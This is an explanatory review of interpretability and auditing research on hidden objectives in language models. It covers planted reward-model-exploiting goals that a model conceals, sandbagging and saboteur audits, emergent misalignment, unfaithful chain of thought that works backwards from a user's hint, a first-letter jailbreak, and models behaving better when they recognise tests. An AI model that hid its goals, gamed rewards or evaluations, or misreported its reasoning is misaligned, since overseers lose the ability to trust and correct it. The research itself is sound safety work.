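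Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has argued in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that evaluations underestimate SAEs by using well-defined tasks, good labels and test data that closely resemble the training data. This objection is somewhat valid for studies of a single task, but it doesn't fit Kantamneni's study well, because that group deliberately corrupted labels and changed the inputs.

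Some of the faults may be fixable. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in December 2024, contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own. If a small dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the general latent must also activate on "short", which discourages absorption. DeepMind's team thought this design substantially reduced absorption. However, when Kantamneni's group compared eight SAE designs, including this one, the newer designs did not produce significantly better probes.

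### SAE evaluations in 2026

Later work has somewhat improved the case for steering with SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled latents using the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They kept only the latents that best matched a tag and chose a steering strength for each one. On several sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and had scored far above SAEs in *AxBench*. Prompting still worked better. Some latents therefore have the effects their labels suggest, but the study tested only the best-matching ones, so it doesn't establish how reliable the others are.

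Absorption remains a standard problem. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with an explicit hierarchy, still measures it with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes how to train an SAE with about a million latents on a single GPU, at least for small language models.

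More efficient training does not show which dictionary to trust. In a paper at a 2026 conference, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this work in cautioning that an SAE's features may not be a complete list. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had been encouraged to find broadly similar latents in two separately trained models, but partial agreement is of limited use for verifying that no features are missing.

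### Missing information and verification

The harmful-intent experiment was encouraging for detection because a linear probe, which takes little compute, could detect harmful intent from the model's activations almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The DeepMind team expected such probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models. It also noted that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior.

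The same result is discouraging for verification. A linear probe needs labeled examples, and nobody can label examples of a hidden goal they do not know about. SAEs attracted so much interest because they need no labels, but they lost relevant information in this comparison. If an SAE fails to cleanly capture harmful intent, a common and fairly obvious property of prompts, researchers have little reason to assume that it would capture a goal the model rarely acts on.

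An inspection of the dictionary can miss a hidden goal because the dictionary has no latent for it, the latent stays off when it matters, or the inspector misunderstands the label. Suppose that the chances of avoiding these three failures are 60%, 80% and 90%. The inspection would then find a hidden goal about 43% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), and a clean result would lower a 10% risk of a hidden goal only to 5.9%. These percentages are invented, and no experiment has measured the real ones for hidden goals. But the evidence on missing concepts, absorption and misleading labels gives reason to doubt that any of the real ones is close to 100%.

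The setback was greatest for enumerative safety, which depends on a complete and accurate list of features. Marks wrote that people who had valued SAEs as a step toward that goal "probably do have a big update to make". Marks had hoped for less, believing that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a vague, approximate understanding of a model should already help. That was still possible in March 2025, when Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs in an audit of a model with a planted hidden objective.

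## The search for a planted hidden objective, March 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues reported a blind test in which four teams of researchers tried to identify a hidden objective planted in a model. Most earlier tests of SAEs used a concept the researchers had chosen in advance, but these teams had to discover the objective themselves. Three teams succeeded, but they had the model's training data as well as its internals, and later work has raised doubts about whether planted goals are a fair test.

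### A model that exploits its grader

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit these instead of giving better answers. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude to do this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all of them fictional, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate even when it doesn't suit the dish.

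Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Anthropic first trained its model on documents about the biases, then fine-tuned it on answers that exploit them. It also used reinforcement learning to make the model exploit the biases and hide its objective. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers in which a model admits to flaws caused by this kind of training, so hiding the objective was also a way to pursue it.

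A model might behave like this after memorizing a few dozen habits. To check, the researchers left five biases out of the later stages of training. In the replication, the model came to exploit those five more often too, although it had only read about them. In another check, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which described a new preference, such as for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. They then asked the model about a different article. During training, the original Claude model's tendency to favor reward models' preferences grew by 11 percentage points. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits, but the effect is modest, and it was much smaller in the Llama version.

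### Four teams with different access

None of the four teams knew the hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so its failure does not show that auditors need to look inside a model. Four teams are also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Whether auditors need to see the internals matters in practice because, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, outside auditors generally have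 only black-box access to models before release.

### Questioning, training data and internals

Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective when asked directly, but only when writing the assistant's side of a conversation. When auditors made the model write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. They also had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behavior. In the original experiment, 1.2% of samples from the first method and 11.4% from the second revealed information about the biases.

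Such low rates can be enough if an auditor draws many samples. With the first method, 100 samples would include at least one revealing text about 70% of the time (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), and with the second, 20 samples would do so about 91% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognize the clue. Both methods use only inputs and outputs, but they require an interface that lets the auditor write outside the usual chat format. They also depend on how thoroughly the developer has trained the model to conceal its objective. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, both rates fell to nearly zero after that training.

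The training data was a more direct source, because Anthropic had planted the objective with documents that spelled out the biases. An auditor who noticed one odd habit could search the data for an explanation. SAEs could reveal concepts that were active even when the conversation gave no reason for them. For example, researchers found latents related to the model's objective that activated even during harmless questions. But Anthropic had trained this SAE on the planted documents too. A goal that arose by accident might come without such documents, which would make both searching the data and using the SAE less useful.

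In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with an AI agent as the investigator. Researchers can run an agent many times from the same starting point, whereas a human team cannot play again once it knows the answer. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability. The company reported that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding the objective.

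Segerie had asked for a counterexample in which researchers discover an unknown goal by examining a model's internals. The March audit comes close. The auditors did not know the goal, but their colleagues had planted it, and the model's internals were only one of the sources they used to find it.

The replication shows how hard it can be to interpret a promising latent. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents, and ranked its latents by their activity at the start of the model's replies. One of the top 20 also activated where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a country's population in parentheses or recommending a movie. It activated on the planted documents too, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to what it had read. But in the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to technical text,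 including chemistry. The researchers, who knew what they were looking for, were unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditor who did not.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

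| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second AI writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second AI writing varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to replies, with a second AI writing varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the second AI | No | 34.5–35.0% |
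| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that use a model's internals improved the final answer only for the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In that group, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. For models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, whether the models had learned from documents or conversations. SAEs gave little benefit in any group.

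One successful SAE-based investigation involved a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The tool ran 50 general questions through the model, listed the most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. The remaining latents included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator followed this clue by questioning the model about AI policy until its answers revealed a bias against regulating AI specifically. The investigator identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 with ordinary chat, but two of the black-box methods that used a second AI each succeeded in 15 of 16.

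In other cases, the investigator had a good clue and didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it, and expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve.

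In the VentureBeat interview, Marks said a developer might support a claim that a model has no hidden goals by having expert auditors look for them: "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often auditors find a hidden goal when one exists, and AuditBench measured this rate for planted behaviors. The best tool found 86.6% of them in the easiest group, while the average across tools in the hardest group was 22.2%. If the chance of a hidden goal was 10% before the audit, failing to find one would lower it to 1.5% at the first rate and to 8.0% at the second. These figures assume that someone could dismiss every wrong guess, which AuditBench did not test, and that real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones.

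### Gains that questioning could also provide

An interpretability tool may seem useful only because nobody questioned the model well enough. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark designed to rule this out. The researchers trained 720 versions of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third received no training in explaining it. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

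When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. In the other two groups, gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each fact influences the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words, gave no reliable benefit. The analysis suggests that these less useful tools mostly reflected which facts were present, not which ones determined the decision. Templeton and colleagues had found a similar difference in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a latent's activity was a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

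Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add for an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output provides about a new decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from the model's earlier decisions and explanations. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. If the output only repeats what the investigator has already learned by asking the model, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction.

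### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The March game included no harmless decoy models, so teams could assume there was something to find, and the game could not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) did include decoys, and its auditors correctly classified only one of five models in the first phase and two of five in the second.

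Auditors have done better when models do not hide their flaws. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work but not to conceal this, and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because its summaries of thousands of test conversations left out clear evidence against the other two. The audit relied on the models' behavior, not their activations, so its success is not evidence for interpretability.

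Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their versions before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and this difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it translated into words such as "culinary". An AI investigator given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to training data in which every example shared a theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

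More realistic training can make a flaw much harder to identify. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in new models that had learned it from the first group's outputs. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into a stage of the developer's original training, which is perhaps the closest match to a flaw that arises unplanned. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find, contrary to what Minder and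 colleagues had reported.

Artificial training could also make a tool look worse than it is, by damaging the model used to test it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a flaw often damages a model's general abilities. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

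In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), supervised by Marks, looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary models without planted flaws, mostly in response to real users' prompts. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI predictor had to judge whether edits like this would change a behavior. SAEs, activation oracles and a third tool that describes activations in words had all helped auditors find planted flaws, but none made the predictor more accurate than when it only read the conversation.

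This result probably isn't due to a weak investigator, since it held for leading models from three companies, and even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. Karvonen and colleagues instead point to a difference between planted and natural behavior. A planted quirk tends to appear as a concept that is active though nothing in the prompt explains it. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt, and the tools' outputs almost never included a statement that one thing caused the other.

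Which result is the better guide to hidden goals depends on when those goals affect a model's behavior. A goal that is active in every conversation might stand out as planted ones do, which would make the March audit informative. A goal that affects only a model's response to particular situations could be closer to the behaviors Karvonen and colleagues studied. Their experiment also excluded steering and other interventions, since these could come close to running the test whose result the predictor had to predict. It therefore doesn't show how well researchers can explain natural misbehavior by changing a model's internals and observing the effect.

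## Tracing the causes of misbehaviour in 2025

In 2025, two research teams ran such interventions on misbehaviour they already knew about. In March, Anthropic published a way to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer, and showed that Claude's written reasoning sometimes misdescribed how it had reached its answer. In June, OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that helped explain why training the model on bad advice about one subject made it behave maliciously on many others. Both Anthropic and OpenAI relied on SAEs or a closely related method, although Google DeepMind had announced, one day before Anthropic's papers came out, that it was deprioritizing SAEs.

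### Building an attribution graph

An SAE can show which concepts are active at one point in a model, but not how one concept leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies those connections using a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each token. The replacement model keeps the attention and swaps the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE learns to copy activations, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few latents at a time. In the cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one:

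aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ a₁ + D₂,ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the strengths of that layer's latents, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder weight matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training minimizes the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million latents.

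On its own, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident, and the two agreed on the most likely next token only 50% of the time. The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine where each token gets its information, at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

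With attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the latents to the output. Suppose a latent for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" latent with strength 2 and weight 0.6, from a "say a capital" latent with strength 1.5 and weight 0.8, and from error nodes that add 0.3. Its total input is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.7, and about 11% of that is unexplained. A real graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by a fifth. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

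In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to complete. Their attribution graph of its computation contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in Haiku itself and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

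Interventions of this kind are essential because the error nodes guarantee matching output however badly the transcoder describes the mechanism, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. A latent that writes directly to many later layers could also make several steps in the original model look like one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph's indirect effects may not exist in the original model, and they rely most on whether an intervention changes the original model's answer as predicted.

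### Working backwards from a hint

The example most relevant to safety involves Claude's chain of thought. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a question that required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude cannot calculate such a cosine directly. The prompt also said that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4.

Claude apparently chose its value for the cosine by working backwards from the answer in the user's hint. Its written reasoning gave the cosine as about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, which led to the user's answer of 4. The attribution graph contained a path from the "4" in the hint and the "5" in the coming multiplication to a latent for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Read on its own, the written reasoning looks like a calculation that happened to confirm the hint, and 0.8 is plausible because the true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.

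Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the latents for "4", "5" or division by 5, which moved Claude's answer away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. They also changed the hint, and Claude's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. When they varied the hint on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude always worked out correctly that the square root of 64 is 8, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

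In a third case, the prompt asked for the cosine without a hint. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of real calculation. The researchers call the answer a guess, but only tentatively, because their method may have missed some calculation.

A black-box test that changed the hint would have been enough to show that the answer depended on it. The graph added an account of how the hint affected the answer, from a single run. It did not explain why Claude used the hint at all. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that latents for sycophancy might be involved, but the choice to use the hint happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. They also chose the example with a clear idea of what they would find.

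The same method helped explain how the model from the March audit acted on its planted objective. One latent for the biases of reward models was active in all 100 short conversations that the team tried, but in only 1 when the team removed the conversation format. In one example, the model was about to add an unrequested rhyme to a poem, a habit that reward models supposedly rated highly. Suppressing the bias latents cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model ended a list of law schools by urging the user to call 911 if they saw a crime (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppressing the latents reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. The model's habit of recommending chocolate, however, depended mostly on other paths. Training had apparently also taught it a link between recipes and chocolate that bypassed the objective.

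### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even the successful graphs revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show the method working better than it usually does.

One of the paper's jailbreaks shows how much can depend on attention, which the graph leaves out. The prompt asked Claude to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word, began to explain, and refused from the second sentence on. According to the graph, it did not refuse at once because it had assembled the word letter by letter without ever representing it as a whole. Latents for the start of a new sentence seemed to help trigger the later refusal. When the researchers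 switched these off with attention fixed, Claude still refused in different words, but when they let attention respond to the change, it went on complying. An auditor who relied on the fixed-attention test would have wrongly concluded that the refusal did not depend on these latents.

The graph also could not show why Claude failed to refuse immediately after writing the word, because it includes only active latents and the question was why others had stayed inactive. This is a serious gap for a safety inspection, where the important fact is often that a safeguard did not operate.

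Each graph covers one output token on one prompt. An experienced researcher could often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, then needed more time for tests. That is fast for explaining a known incident but far too slow for checking everything a model might do. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding no problem with their methods would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Even on the generous assumption that the method would find a hidden goal as often as it gives satisfying insight, finding none would lower a 10% risk only to 7.7%.

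Other groups soon took up the technique. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Wider use did not remove the limits on what a graph contains.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Because they had not deliberately trained the model to show this wider behaviour, it was a more natural test of diagnosis than a model deliberately given a hidden goal.

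In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a request for ten quick ways to make money. The original GPT-4o's list began with freelance work and selling valuables. After training on incorrect car advice, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

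The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. This model's chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or characters from well-known jailbreaks, which suggested a possible cause. GPT-4o does not write out its reasoning before answering, so the team looked for the cause in its activations.

### Comparing a model before and after training

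Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after it learned the bad advice, and calculated for each latent i:

Δᵢ = average strength after training − average strength before training

They ranked the latents by this increase and kept the top 1,000. An increase may only be a side effect of the misbehaviour, so they steered the original model with each of the 1,000 to see which ones made it misbehave. They adjusted the steering strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. Ten latents stood out, and the strongest was only tenth in the original ranking, so the ranking alone would not have identified it as the strongest.

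In ordinary text, this latent responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others among the ten respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad data made such answers less common. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Across the models the team examined, the increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

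The researchers concluded that GPT-4o had probably learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice had strengthened the ones who would give it. A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a villain starts with a probability of 1% and the usual assistant with 99%, and that the villain gives bad car advice 90% of the time and the assistant 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one bad answer raises the villain's probability to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. A character that is bad in general can therefore become the most likely explanation of bad advice on one subject, although training a network is not literally Bayesian updating.

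If the villain is only one of many characters the model can play, restoring the assistant should also be easy. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained slightly above their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

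The first analysis covered only latents that had become more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined those that had become less active. The latent whose activity fell most was normally most active where the assistant begins its reply. Turning this "assistant persona" latent back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. Turning it down in a healthy model had a limited effect, so losing the assistant persona was probably part of the cause but not enough by itself.

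### A replication in four open models

OpenAI published its steering results for GPT-4o mainly as charts, and outsiders could not repeat them on the same model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on four open models, using public SAEs. They compared each model trained on bad advice with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, to rule out changes caused by the subject alone.

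| Model | Highest misalignment rate after bad training | Highest rate from steering one latent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored", much like the one in GPT-4o. Steering with random latents from the same pool almost never produced coherent misalignment. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less in the three models with reported figures, compared with 2% to 5% for the latents the researchers selected based on their descriptions. Still, only about a fifth of the selected latents worked, and a larger increase during training did not predict a stronger steering effect.

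Steering also reduced misbehavior. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, turning up a latent for the assistant's role lowered its rate of misbehavior from 22.9% to 1.7%. But for Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the latent that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it. A latent that can make an aligned model misbehave is therefore not always the one responsible in a misaligned model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when steering causes misbehavior through the same mechanism as training. Evidence that a latent is responsible should include tests of both adding it to an aligned model and subtracting it from the misaligned one.

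### Persona vectors

Such a direction can be found without an SAE. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI note that Soligo and colleagues had found a direction for general misalignment by subtracting average activations, and that adding or removing it had similar effects. The OpenAI team still thought SAEs had helped it make progress faster than simpler methods would have.

In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors, which make this subtraction a standard procedure. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Researchers describe a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and write pairs of instructions that encourage and discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model discards answers that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The vector is the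 difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

The protocol uses 20 questions and five versions of each instruction, which gives 100 answers per side. Besides steering, researchers can use the vector to check whether fine-tuning is moving a model toward the trait and to filter out training data that would move it that way. Finding the vector takes much less compute than training an SAE with millions of latents, but researchers have to name the trait first, as they do with a probe, whereas the SAE comparison had turned up sarcasm without anyone looking for it.

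Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found evidence that these characters predate fine-tuning. Using public checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, they extracted vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining that still steered the finished chat model. The representation nevertheless changed considerably, as the early and final vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction.

A model can also fail to supply the examples that the method requires. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" answers, so there was nothing to subtract. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant made the original model express the trait, although refusals still appeared in its chain of thought. The standard procedure had missed a direction that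 the original model already had. A model that hid a trait by giving harmless answers, rather than refusing openly, could cause the same problem.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Besides explaining misbehavior after the fact, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "early warning system" for it and had some evidence that it could work. When they mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Scores rose above zero only somewhere between 25% and 75% bad data. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0%, but further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

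A misalignment score of 0% turned out to be weaker evidence that a model was aligned than it seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models that looked aligned, using prompts that resembled the bad part of their training data. When the bad data was code, they asked the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
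|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% ("I feel bored on a fishing trip") |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% |

The calculation with the villain helps explain the first two rows. Once the data includes good answers on other subjects, it no longer fits a character who is bad everywhere, only one who is bad around fish. The model still generalised beyond its training, since nothing in the fish recipes had taught it to give malicious answers about boredom.

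The last row qualifies OpenAI's claim that corrective training is easy, but does not refute the result with 120 examples. Dubiński and colleagues used general chat data, whereas OpenAI's most successful correction used secure code, which is closer to the original problem. Further training also made the misbehavior much rarer, though some remained after 10,000 examples and would be easy to miss. If 0.41% of answers were misaligned, an auditor who guessed the right cue and read 100 answers would have only a 34% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

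A warning from inside the model would be most valuable when nobody yet knows how the model misbehaves, but this is also where OpenAI's method is least tested. OpenAI's researchers used the known misbehaviour first to choose questions on which to compare the models, and then to decide which latents caused it. The first step could be done without that knowledge, since the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100 when the researchers compared activations on the training data alone. They had no equivalent for the second step, because testing whether a latent causes a behaviour requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

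Wang and colleagues called the work "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of SAEs and similar methods, but also a relatively straightforward audit. The misbehavior was already known, frequent and easy to grade, and came from brief training on one narrow subject. A developer checking a new model has none of these advantages. The toxic persona latent responds to characters who sound cruel or reckless, and there is little reason to expect it to respond to a model that pursues a hidden goal while remaining polite and helpful.

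## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests, September 2025

Anthropic faced this harder task in September 2025, when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model did better on alignment tests than its predecessors, but its outputs also included remarks about being tested much more often. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model, describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and measured how much worse it then behaved. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first audit of a leading model's internals before its release.

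### Why recognition spoils a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. A crash test predicts what a car will do on the road because the car cannot tell the difference. A language model sometimes can, and if it then behaves better, its scores no longer predict its behavior in use. The rate of misbehavior that testers observe is

observed rate = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₂

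where r is the share of tests that the model recognizes, m₁ is its rate of misbehavior when it recognizes a test, and m₂ is its rate when it takes the situation to be real.

Suppose that the model never misbehaves in tests it recognizes (m₁ = 0) but misbehaves in 10% of those it doesn't (m₂ = 10%). If it recognizes 80 out of 100 tests, it will misbehave in only 2 of the 100. Testers could discard every test in which the model says it suspects a test. If it always says so, 20 tests remain, and the measured rate is the true rate for unrecognized tests, 2 in 20. But if it says so only half the time, 60 tests remain, and the measured rate is 2 in 60, or 3.3%.

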